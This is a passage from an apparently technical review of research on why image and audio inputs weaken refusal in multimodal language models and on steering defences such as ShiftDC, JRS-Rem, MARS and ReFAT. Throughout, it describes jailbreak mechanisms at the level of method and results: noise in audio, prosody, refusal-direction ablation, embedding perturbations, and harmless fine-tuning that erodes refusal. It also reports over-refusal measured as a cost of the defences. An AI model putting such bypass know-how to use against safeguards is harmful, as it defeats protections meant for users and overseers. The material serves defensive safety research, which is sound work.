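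The team then used activation patching. They found the MLP neurons that the noise changed most and replaced their activations with those from a run on the clean recording. In Qwen2-Audio, patching 5% of the backbone's neurons raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to 96.3%, and patching 20% raised it to 99.1%. Patching the most affected neurons restored safety with fewer replacements than patching neurons chosen at random.

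These experiments show that activations in the backbone are part of the path from the noise to the harmful answer. They don't identify refusal neurons, because the team chose neurons for their sensitivity to noise. Besides, restoring enough clean activations should bring back the clean run's behaviour, whatever those activations represent.

In practice, a defender would not have the clean recording. Djanibekov and colleagues suggest approximating it with denoising software. They measured safety with the clean recording but usefulness with denoised audio, so the two scores do not describe a single working defence. Denoising alone stopped 99.2% of attacks but lowered answer quality from 6.77 to 6.28 on a ten-point scale. Patching 5% of the backbone's neurons with values from denoised audio kept answer quality at 6.80.

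Their safety score can also count a broken model as safe. Adding a constant to 0.1% of the audio encoder's neurons stopped every attack by this measure, but the model's word error rate on clean speech rose from 2.6% to 85.9%. The attacks probably failed because the model could no longer understand the requests.

The scoring may also explain a disagreement about LLaMA-Omni. In SPIRIT, Djanibekov and colleagues report that no clean harmful recording succeeded against the model, but Foo and Lee excluded it because it refused almost nothing. SPIRIT counts an attack as successful only if the reply contains a phrase such as "Sure" or "I can help", so it may miss harmful answers without such a phrase.

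### How harmless training weakens refusal

Developers often fine-tune an audio model on recordings from a new setting. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports that this can weaken refusal even when all the training data is harmless. The researchers froze the audio encoders and trained the backbones of three models on spoken questions. Some training sets contained the questions whose embeddings were closest to those of harmful requests.

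In the worst case, attack success on Kimi-Audio rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. Training on a random quarter of the same dataset raised it only to 5.4%. But attack success did not rise steadily with the amount of data, since a random half produced 2.9% and a random three quarters 32.7%. It is therefore hard to say exactly how much of the damage was due to proximity.

Roh and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, using requests that each original model refused and requests that it answered. They then measured the projections of activations onto this direction before and after training. The table gives approximate values at layer 26.

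| Model and training | Projection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 186 | 7.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, closest quarter as speech | 34 | 20.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, closest three quarters as speech | 8 | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 310 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, closest quarter as speech | 37 | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, closest quarter as text | 42 | 16.4% |

Training Audio Flamingo 3 on transcripts of the same closest quarter kept its projection near the original value and reduced attack success to 2.1%. The effect in that model therefore depended on whether the training data was speech or text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, text training also suppressed the signal and led to more harmful answers than speech training.

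The projection onto the refusal direction is only a rough guide to behaviour. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it was slightly higher after text training than after speech training, but so was attack success. With speech training, attack success was below 10% despite an 88% fall in the projection. The direction may be unreliable in this model because it was computed by comparing 519 refused requests with only one answered request. Audio Flamingo 3's direction is more credible because that model answered 40 requests.

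Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer refuse. They base this mainly on the frozen encoders producing the same features as before. That rules out damage to the encoder, but recognising a harmful request also depends on the backbone, which training changed. A harmfulness probe or intervention inside the backbone would be a better test.

The models could still refuse. A system prompt telling them to decline harmful requests cut attack success to between zero and 0.6% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, even in versions that fine-tuning had made much less likely to refuse. The prompt might restore the original refusal signal or produce refusals through a different mechanism.

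### Weaker signals without retraining

A modality-induced shift comes from changing the input while the model's weights stay fixed, unlike fine-tuning, which changes the weights. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) examines how the manner of speaking affects Qwen2-Audio. At layer 14, the projection onto a refusal direction was 0.42 for neutral speech, −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for a commanding voice and −0.31 for a panicked one. The commanding recordings used a different speaker. The paper treats the result as exploratory because unfamiliar inputs or altered attention could also explain it.

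In Lin and colleagues' test of the same model, delivery had little effect on behaviour. Out of 50 recordings in each group, attacks succeeded on one original, two with laughter, and none with a celebrity accent or added emphasis. The results for laughter may not apply to panicked speech, and because the model refused nearly all of these requests, the test could easily miss a small shift.

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) examines omni-modal models, which accept several kinds of input. It introduces AdvBench-Omni, a dataset designed to separate the effect of modality from the effect of the request's meaning. The paper reports that the refusal vector shrinks in the middle layers, which it calls mid-layer dissolution. It also finds a refusal direction shared across modalities, so the signal can weaken while its direction remains useful.

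If the refusal vector is a difference in means, its shrinkage is the same loss of separation that Guo and colleagues describe. Adding one fixed vector to every activation would not widen the gap between harmful and harmless requests, so steering has to be stronger for the harmful ones.

The paper's remedy, OmniSteer, extracts one refusal vector using singular value decomposition, a method that can find the main direction shared by several vectors. Small adapters then set how strongly to apply that vector for each input. Refusal of harmful inputs rose from 69.9% to 91.2%, while general capabilities remained largely intact.

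However, general benchmarks can miss over-refusal. When Lin and colleagues tested AdaShield on Qwen2-Audio, refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2.8% on a general audio benchmark, but from 21.6% to 36.0% on harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones.

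## Whether unfamiliar embeddings alone explain the loss of refusal

Refusal training covered only text, so image patches, sounds and soft prompts may weaken refusal simply because their embeddings match no word in the backbone's vocabulary.

An input is out-of-distribution when the process that produced the training data would rarely or never have produced it. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 embeddings in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a projector can place an image patch anywhere between or beyond them. An input can also be out-of-distribution when every vector in it is a word embedding, as in a string of 576 random words.

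### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure compares an image vector with its closest word embedding, using cosine similarity or ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, instead compared whole groups of vectors, using a measure called the modality integration rate (MIR). At each layer it compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the image vectors ($v$) with those of the text vectors ($t$), then sums over layers:

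$$\mathrm{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right) \right]_k$$

The calculation first rescales the vectors and removes outliers. The team also measured plain distances at the input of one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other.

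Models with a larger MIR gave more unsafe answers on HADES, with a correlation of 0.71. The comparison covers only about five models, and with five, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong nearly one time in five. The models also differ in their training data and projectors, so changing MIR within one model would be a better test.

### Moving images closer to words

Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, replaced each image vector with the word embedding that had the highest cosine similarity to it. The table gives the percentage of answers, before and after the replacement, that a safety classifier judged unsafe. SPA-VL is a set of harmful questions about pictures, and the VLSafe column covers 100 requests from the VLSafe dataset.

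| Model | SPA-VL | VLSafe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04 → 39.25 | 78 → 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75 → 24.91 | 61 → 41 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79 → 35.09 | 77 → 47 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55 → 21.51 | 15 → 7 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that images bypass refusal mainly because their vectors are outliers. The drop on SPA-VL has another possible explanation. Offensive pictures turned into related harmful words, which a backbone trained on text can refuse even if the familiarity of their vectors has no effect of its own. This can't easily explain the larger drops on VLSafe, where the photographs are harmless and the harm is stated in the text.

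LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave unsafe answers to 40% of the VLSafe requests when every vector in its input was a word embedding. Liu, Shang and colleagues found a rate of about 2% for the same model with text alone, although they used a different judge. The remaining unsafe answers could come from the strange word sequence or from information the words still carry about the picture. Replacing the mapped words with random ones would help separate these possibilities.

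Yang and colleagues reduced the distance during training. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty while the projector learns from captioned images. For $m$ image vectors $v_a$ and the $n$ word embeddings $t_b$ of the accompanying text, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert v_a - t_b \rVert^2$$

ReGap lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average unsafe rate across seven tests from 50.4% to 44.8%. The model's backbone averaged 12.4% on text alone, so ReGap closed about 15% of the gap between the model and its backbone. It helped most when HADES requests came with real photographs, lowering the rate from 68.3% to 52.0%, compared with 26.1% for text. On FigStep, which prints the harmful request in the picture, the rate barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%. The average rate fell more in ShareGPT4V, from 39.5% to 30.6%, and in MiniGPT-4, from 54.4% to 30.1% on HADES alone.

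These results don't show how safe the model would be if images truly resembled text. Averaging the penalty over the words gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\lVert v_a - t_b\rVert^2 = \lVert v_a - \bar{t}\,\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average embedding of the text. The penalty therefore pulls every patch towards one average point, which is usually not a word itself. An image vector can get much closer to text by this measure and still be unlike anything the backbone saw in training.

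Another way to test the explanation is to train the backbone on unfamiliar vectors. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse under attack, by applying each to the text backbone before attaching the image encoder. R2D2 trains on harmful requests with optimised strings of real tokens, while CAT perturbs the embeddings, so it covers points between words. On FigStep, 43.0% of attacks failed without either method, 63.4% with R2D2 and 88.6% with CAT. CAT also did better against images containing optimised noise.

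That is good evidence that limited coverage of the embedding space contributes to the problem. But CAT made the model less safe on MM-SafetyBench, where the share of attacks that failed fell from 64.8% to 58.2%. The harmful content in that benchmark is in the picture rather than the accompanying text, so a backbone that tolerates unfamiliar vectors still has to recognise what the picture shows.

Zhao and colleagues' own model replaces each image patch with one of 16,000 learned codes. The model stopped over 96% of attacks on both benchmarks, but it also uses a separate detector to reject images classified as harmful before the backbone processes them. The codes also blur the image, which may make requests printed in it harder to read. And the codes are not word embeddings, so this result is weak evidence on whether familiar vectors restore refusal.

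### Directions from refusal to answering

Two vectors can be equally far from a word's embedding and affect refusal in opposite ways. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) developed a theory of refusal-escape directions, which are small changes to the input embeddings that move the model from refusing towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful in the same way.

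Let $X$ hold the embeddings of a harmful request, and let $Y$ be a direction in the final hidden state that points from refusal to answering. The matrix of derivatives $J(X)$ describes how small changes in the input alter that state. Its transpose (strictly, adjoint), applied to $Y$, gives the input change that most increases the answering signal. The theory then removes the part of this change that lies in $U(X)$, the set of directions that affect the model's interpretation of the harm:

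$$R_Y(X) = P_{U(X)^\perp}\left(J(X)^* Y\right)$$

Suppose the input has two coordinates and the interpretation of harm depends only on the first. If the answering signal has gradient $(3, 4)$, the escape direction is $(0, 4)$. A step of 0.1 in the second coordinate raises the answering signal by 0.4 and leaves the interpretation unchanged.

Chen and colleagues trace these directions to five sources: normalisation, attention, MLPs, the residual connections and a mismatch at the end of the network. This mismatch is the part of the answering direction $Y$ that doesn't depend on how the model interprets the harm. The five contributions add up exactly to $R_Y(X)$.

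The theory assumes that at every point in some region of harmful inputs, a subspace $U(X)$ contains all the small changes that affect the interpretation of harm. For the safety-utility trade-off, it also assumes that the relevant functions are real-analytic (described by a power series around each point) on a connected region that includes harmful and harmless inputs. Two such functions that agree on a small open area must agree everywhere in that region. Normalisation, the residual connections and the final mismatch almost always contribute something, so attention and the MLPs would have to cancel their effects. If cancelling them exactly on harmful inputs requires different behaviour from answering harmless inputs well, no single set of weights can do both.

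This trade-off is limited because the theorem rules out only *exact* cancellation. A model can still refuse reliably if its refusal signal varies slightly, as long as the signal stays on the right side of the threshold. The theorem also assumes that the two requirements conflict and gives no estimate of how much usefulness a safer model would lose.

Chen and colleagues tested five text models on pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmful request the model refused and an attack version it answered. Adding empty token positions to a refused request produced a nonzero escape direction. This follows largely from the set-up, because they defined the harm-related directions using only the original positions, so any influence from a new position counts as escape. An image also adds hundreds of positions, but they did not test whether real pictures move activations along these directions.

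Escape directions also exist around ordinary word embeddings, so the theory can explain a loss of refusal without unfamiliar inputs. Reversing an escape direction should strengthen refusal.

### Soft prompts that strengthen refusal

Learned vectors can do this in practice. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied eight text models with about 7 billion parameters each. They found that written safety prompts moved both harmful and harmless requests towards refusal, but did little to help the models distinguish between them.

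The team then turned a safety prompt into a soft prompt, starting the training from its word embeddings. They fitted a function $f$ that estimates the tendency to refuse from the last token's activation. If $x_0$ is the activation with the original prompt and $x_\theta$ the activation with the learned one, the main term of the training loss is

$$L_r = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\left(f(x_\theta) - f(x_0)\right) & \text{harmful request} \\ -\log\left(1 - \sigma\left(f(x_\theta) - f(x_0)\right)\right) & \text{harmless request} \end{cases}$$

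where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Minimising this loss pushes harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it.

On 100 AdvBench requests, the models complied with an average of 49.4% without a safety prompt, 10.3% with the written prompt and 1.4% with the learned one. The learned prompt also reduced refusals of harmless requests from 7.1% to 2.0%. Without the refusal term $L_r$, compliance with harmful requests stayed at 10.0%, so the gain depended on moving activations in the right direction.

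The learned vectors stayed very close to the embeddings of real words. In 18 of 24 optimised prompts, the nearest words were exactly those of the original prompt, and in the other six they differed slightly. A small displacement can therefore strengthen refusal considerably, but these vectors are too close to word embeddings to show how distant ones affect refusal.

In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of extra input, both starting from small random values instead of words. One is a set of 100 or 300 vectors inserted between the image and the text, and the other is a pattern added to the image. They trained both on 1,000 examples: 400 harmful pictures with harmless-sounding questions, 400 harmless pictures with similarly worded questions, and 200 general requests. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the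 percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Model | No learned input | Learned vectors | Learned image pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.84 / 0.25 | 81.89 / 0.50 | 84.23 / 7.75 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 18.95 / 0.50 | 65.56 / 1.75 | 64.54 / 5.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.70 / 0 | 51.98 / 1.50 | 49.51 / 6.25 |

Training covered only gore, pornography, insulting gestures and guns, but refusals also rose for political, privacy and racial harms. Training also needed the similarly worded harmless questions, because models trained without them refused 90% to 99% of such questions. The harmless requests in the table are general, so they may understate how often the models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

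Li and colleagues argue that the learned inputs reactivate the backbone's existing text safety mechanism. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, activations for harmful and harmless text diverged between about layers 9 and 20, while those for harmful and harmless image inputs did not. Either learned input changed activations more for harmful image requests than for harmless ones, and this difference grew across the same layers. This overlap is consistent with their account, but the learned inputs could also have created a new route to refusal through those layers. They could test for a shared mechanism by ablating the text refusal direction and checking whether the new refusals disappear.

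### Training a model to refuse without the refusal signal

If inputs weaken refusal by moving activations in a particular direction, training the model with its activations shifted that way should make refusal more robust. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) first examined four kinds of text attack. The average shift in activations from each attack pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would predict. Resetting activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests stopped most of the attacks from working.

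Their training method, ReFAT, takes the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, subtracts it while the model processes some of the harmful training requests, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates this difference every four steps because training changes the activations. The table compares ReFAT with other methods on Llama-3-8B, including latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the residual stream to encourage harmful replies and trains the model to resist. The first three result columns give attack success rates in percent, and the last gives the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

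| Training | No attack | Optimised text suffix | Refusal direction ablated | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.4 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 7.4 | 11.8 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed activations (LAT) | 3.3 | 9.1 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
| Refusal signal removed (ReFAT) | 7.6 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 97.6 |

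ReFAT's advantage under ablation is expected because it trains on nearly the same intervention. It also halved the success of the text suffix, which is more informative because the suffix never appeared in its training. But LAT and CAT did slightly better against the suffix, so removing one direction during training doesn't cover every way an input can weaken refusal. Yu and colleagues found that their trained Llama model still gave harmful answers to some attacks that pushed it into Italian or very informal English. They suggest computing the direction from more varied instructions.

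Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, though they had expected the perturbations to spread it over more. In their comparison of three versions of Llama 2 7B, two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training with perturbed embeddings.

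A more concentrated signal may be easier to remove. When Abbas and colleagues ablated each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the model trained on perturbed embeddings 38.1%. The difference between the LAT model and the original is within the margin of error, but the model trained on perturbed embeddings clearly refused more than either. In this model, training on unfamiliar inputs made refusal harder to remove than training on altered activations did.

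Both teams tested only text models. ReFAT would be especially useful to test on a vision-language model. If a blank image works mainly by lowering the refusal signal, ReFAT should reduce the image's effect.

### Distance and direction

Unfamiliarity is not enough to weaken refusal, since the security tensors match no words and make models refuse more. Those tensors are optimised, however, and in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) found that even random perturbations of embeddings can weaken refusal in open models.

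Ordinary images can also raise or lower refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports that adding any image, even a blank one, raises Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal of harmful requests from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%. This is evidence against unfamiliar embeddings alone causing the loss of refusal, but it isn't decisive, because the model may have learned during training to refuse harmful requests that come with images. Images would then no longer be unfamiliar to its refusal mechanism.

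For older models such as LLaVA-1.5, the evidence suggests that refusal depends on both an image's distance from word embeddings and the direction of its displacement. Text training leaves the model's behaviour poorly constrained far from word embeddings, and the direction of displacement then determines whether refusal rises or falls. Moving image vectors closer to words made LLaVA safer, but the experiments changed distance and direction together. Re-centring activations with neutral images also changes both. Researchers could separate the two by reversing only the part of an image's displacement that affects refusal while keeping its distance from the nearest word the same. If direction is decisive, LLaVA should refuse again even though its input is just as unfamiliar.

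## How steering methods correct the shift

Several defences reverse part of an image's effect on the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. They differ in how they estimate that effect, how far they move the activations and which inputs they apply to.

The two-dimensional example helps compare the steering methods. The first coordinate is the position along the refusal direction, and the second holds visual content. The model refuses only when the first coordinate exceeds 2, and an image moves a harmful request from $(4, 1)$ to $(1.5, 3)$.

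### Subtracting the whole effect of a blank image

Liu and colleagues based CMRM on their finding that even a blank image makes LLaVA answer harmful requests. They take the activation for a request without an image, subtract the activation for a request with a blank image, and add a multiple of the difference to the activation with the real image:

$$x' = x_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(x_{\text{text}} - x_{\text{blank}})$$

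$\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The method needs neither captions nor examples of successful attacks. It reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to as low as 3.15%, close to the model's 1.91% on text-only VLSafe requests.

Suppose a blank image moves the harmful request from $(4, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives $(2, -1)$, and adding this vector once to $(1.5, 3)$ gives $(3.5, 2)$. The model refuses again, but the activation has lost a third of its visual coordinate. A larger $\alpha$ would strengthen refusal and reduce the visual coordinate further. The correction can also be too large for some inputs. If a harmless request with a picture sits at 1 on the refusal axis, the same vector moves it to 3, and the model refuses it by mistake.

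Liu and colleagues attribute the unsafe answers to activations leaving the region that text inputs occupy, where the backbone learned to refuse. CMRM moves activations back towards that region, so its success is consistent with their explanation. But the vector in the example also has a component of 2 along the refusal direction, which could restore refusal even if distance from the text region had no effect.

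Researchers could test the two parts separately. Adding only $(0, -1)$ would move the activation to $(1.5, 2)$, which is closer to the text request but no closer to refusal. If a real model started refusing after such a correction, distance from text would itself affect whether the model refuses.

### Copying the refusal coordinate from a caption

Zou and colleagues designed ShiftDC to keep the visual content. It uses their direction $s$, which points from harmful to harmless text requests. For each new input, the model writes a caption of the picture, and a second pass records the activation for the request with the caption in place of the picture. The modality-induced shift is $m = x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}$, and ShiftDC removes only its component along $s$:

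$$x' = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

If the captioned request sits at $(4, 1)$ and the request with its image sits at $(1.5, 3)$, the shift is $(-2.5, 2)$. If $s$ points along $(-1, 0)$, the shift's component along $s$ is $(-2.5, 0)$. Subtracting this component from $(1.5, 3)$ gives $(4, 3)$, which restores the refusal coordinate to its value in text and leaves the visual coordinate at 3.

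Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ shows what the correction does in general:

$$x' \cdot s = x_{\text{image}} \cdot s - m \cdot s = x_{\text{caption}} \cdot s$$

ShiftDC replaces the refusal coordinate of a request containing an image with the coordinate of the same request when a caption replaces the image. This should limit over-refusal, because a harmless request gets the coordinate of its own harmless captioned version. Zou and colleagues asked four models to classify inputs from three sets of ordinary questions about images as safe or unsafe. ShiftDC raised the share of harmless inputs that a model labelled unsafe by at most 1.6 percentage points. None of these sets focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the most likely to cause over-refusal.

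Because ShiftDC copies from text, it also can't produce a refusal that the backbone wouldn't give for the caption. The paper lists LLaVA-1.5-7B's results for eight of the 13 categories in MM-SafetyBench and an average for all 13. The average for the other five can be calculated from these, assuming that each category has equal weight. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent for pictures that combine a generated scene with printed words.

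| Categories | Text alone | With picture | With picture and ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight listed, such as fraud and malware | 22.5 | 53.3 | 10.3 |
| Other five, such as legal and financial advice | 92.0 | 98.1 | 96.9 |
| All 13 | 49.2 | 70.5 | 43.6 |

ShiftDC had a large effect in the categories where the model often refused text requests and almost none in the others, where the model answers the questions in any form. The average of 43.6% combines both groups. The team counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which probably overstates the harm in the second group. On FigStep, where the picture contains the printed request, ShiftDC reduced the same model's ASR from 62.4% to 8.5%. The model's score on ordinary visual questions in MM-Vet barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4.

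Zou and colleagues assume that the image makes a harmful request look safer to the model and that removing this distortion restores the correct judgement. But a caption can add openly harmful words, which move activations towards refusal by themselves. ShiftDC may work because it adds the effect of those words, whether or not the image distorted anything.

The team's check on the mechanism has the same problem. After the correction, the models classified image inputs as safe or unsafe about as accurately as text inputs, and a plot showed separate activations for harmful and harmless inputs. But copying coordinates from captions would separate the activations even if the images themselves had left no usable sign of harm in them.

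### Removing movement towards compliance

JRS-Rem, from Wei and colleagues, removes an image's movement along their jailbreak direction $d$, which points from refused to answered harmful requests. It compares each input with the same request without its image, so it needs no caption. The method first measures how closely the image's shift $\Delta = x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{text}}$ follows that direction:

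$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\Delta \cdot d}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

If $\tilde{s}$ exceeds 0.2, the method subtracts the movement along $d$ from the last token's activation when the model is about to write its first token:

$$x' = x_{\text{image}} - (\Delta \cdot d)\, d$$

With $d = (-1, 0)$, the image in the example moves the request 2.5 units towards compliance. The whole shift has length $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.20$, so $\tilde{s} = 2.5/3.20 \approx 0.78$. JRS-Rem applies its correction and moves the activation to $(4, 3)$, the same point that ShiftDC moves it to.

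Wei and colleagues chose the threshold because $\tilde{s}$ was usually above 0.3 for successful attacks and below 0.1 for benign inputs. But $\tilde{s}$ is a cosine, so it depends on the direction of the shift, not its size. An image that moved the request by $(-2.5, 13)$ would lower the refusal coordinate just as much, yet $\tilde{s}$ would be only 0.19. JRS-Rem would therefore leave the activation unchanged, and the model would comply.

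The direction $d$ can also include visual content if the refused and answered examples had different pictures. With $d = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the movement to subtract is 3.1 units, and the corrected activation is about $(3.4, 0.5)$. The model refuses, but the activation loses most of its visual coordinate. In practice, the correction had little effect on tests of general ability. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 32.1 to 31.6 on MM-Vet and didn't change on ScienceQA or MME.

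JRS-Rem also lowered ASR in two models besides LLaVA. ASR fell from 71.7% to 2.1% for ShareGPT4V-7B on openly harmful HADES requests, and from 73.1% to 5.7% for InternVL-Chat-19B on MM-SafetyBench. In LLaVA, directions computed from three datasets and three kinds of picture had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7, which helps explain why one direction worked across benchmarks.

Its success on innocently worded requests is harder to explain. As with ShiftDC, removing all the movement along $d$ gives the activation the same coordinate along $d$ as the request without its image. Without the image, the model usually refuses an openly harmful request. But a text such as "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" is harmless without its image, so the correction should leave the model willing to answer. Yet on HADES requests of this kind, ASR fell from 67.0% to 35.3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 66.8%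 to 9.2% in ShareGPT4V-7B and from 67.7% to 3.6% in InternVL-Chat-19B.

A model may be more likely to refuse when a request refers to a missing picture, which would move the baseline towards refusal. Corrections could also build up, because JRS-Rem can act at every layer. It estimates the shifts in two extra passes, and if those passes run without corrections, each layer subtracts its full shift even though earlier corrections have already removed part of it. In the example, two full subtractions would take the refusal coordinate from 1.5 to 6.5, well past its value of 4 in text. JRS-Rem would then push activations towards refusal in general, as well as undoing the image's effect.

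### Amplifying the signal that remains

ShiftDC and JRS-Rem both need extra passes for each input. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* avoids these with a method called MARS, which starts from the re-centred activation $h_c = h - \mu$. The team computes $\mu$, the average for randomly coloured pictures, only once. The method then keeps only a positive projection onto the refusal direction $\hat{r}$:

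$$v = \max(0,\; h_c \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

When the projection is negative, $v$ is zero and the activation stays as it was. Otherwise, MARS limits the step by the distance to the nearer of two averages computed from text, one for accepted requests and one for refused requests:

$$\rho = \min\left(\lVert h_c - \mu_{\text{accepted}} \rVert,\; \lVert h_c - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert\right), \qquad h' = h + \frac{\rho}{\lVert v \rVert + \epsilon}\, v$$

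The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The purpose of the limit is to keep the activation near regions that text inputs occupy.

Because $v$ is a positive multiple of $\hat{r}$, dividing it by its length gives $\hat{r}$, so the step is almost exactly $\rho\hat{r}$. The sign of the input's projection towards refusal determines whether the step is applied, but the size of the projection doesn't affect the step's length. An input barely on the refusal side can therefore be pushed as far as one well along it.

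In the example, suppose that coloured pictures average $(1, 2.5)$ and that the centred text averages are $(-2, 0)$ for accepted requests and $(2, 0)$ for refused ones. After re-centring, the harmful request with its image is at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its projection is positive and the nearer average is 1.58 away, so MARS pushes the original activation by that distance, from $(1.5, 3)$ to about $(3.1, 3)$, and the model refuses. A harmless picture at $(0.7, 3)$ projects to −0.3, so MARS does not move it. Another harmless picture at $(1.1, 3)$ projects to 0.1, so MARS pushes it by 1.96, also to about $(3.1, 3)$, and the model refuses it by mistake.

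MARS computes the refusal direction from MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones. It uses one layer for each model, chosen with three scores: whether the refusal direction stays similar on new data, how well the layer separates safe from unsafe requests, and how far safe requests lie from the boundary. Because the requests and scores are based on text, MARS needs no harmful images. It steers only the prompt and the first generated token.

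The table shows results before and after MARS, in percent. The models captioned safe and unsafe pictures from VISU and answered innocent questions about harmful videos. MMMU-Pro tests general visual reasoning.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | Harmful videos refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | – | 26.5 → 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 34.8 → 34.8 |
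| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 39.3 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 35.6 → 24.5 |

Qwen3-VL gained the most on videos, at 59.4 points. InternVL 3.5 gained 59.2 points on pictures but only 7.2 on videos, so a direction that transfers from text to pictures doesn't necessarily transfer to video. Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe pictures but lost 11.1 points on MMMU-Pro, so a model that rarely refuses easy, harmless inputs can still become much less useful elsewhere.

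Steering can increase refusals more than it increases safe replies. With MARS, InternVL 3.5 refused 88.3% of HADES attacks, up from 16.7%, but the share of replies that a safety classifier judged safe rose only from 62.6% to 79.8%. At least 8.5% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe. The classifier may have made mistakes, or the model may have apologized and then given harmful help, which is plausible when steering stops after the first generated token.

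Without re-centring, some models refused most safe pictures (99.2% in Molmo2 and 63.9% in InternVL 3.5). This supports the paper's claim that pictures share an offset towards refusal, which the method must remove before it can use the sign of the projection correctly. Steering every layer, rather than a single layer, reduced refusal of unsafe pictures to below 1% in Gemma 3 and Molmo2. It also lowered their MMMU-Pro scores, probably because so many changes disrupted the models in general.

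MARS is based on the assumption that image inputs still carry a refusal signal, but one too weak or too well hidden by the common offset to produce a refusal. The method uses no labels for the pictures, so the higher refusal rate for unsafe pictures than for safe ones is good evidence that some signal survives. This difference is weaker evidence about why the original model complied, because the method also adds its own push toward refusal.

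### Building the correction from refusals

A steering vector can also come straight from refusals, with no estimate of what the image changed. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation Revision*, paired harmful image requests with a refusing reply and a complying reply, and subtracted the average activation for the complying replies from the average for the refusing ones. They tried adding the resulting vector $r_l$ after a whole layer:

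$$x_{l+1} = x'_l + \mathrm{MLP}(x'_l) + \alpha r_l$$

Here $x'_l$ is the residual stream after attention. They also tried adding separate vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, which worked best. A few hundred examples were enough. Across three VLMs, the best version cut ASR by an average of 48.94% on SafeBench and 52.98% on MM-SafetyBench. Accuracy fell by 7.72% on ScienceQA and 1.17% on GQA, another visual question-answering test.

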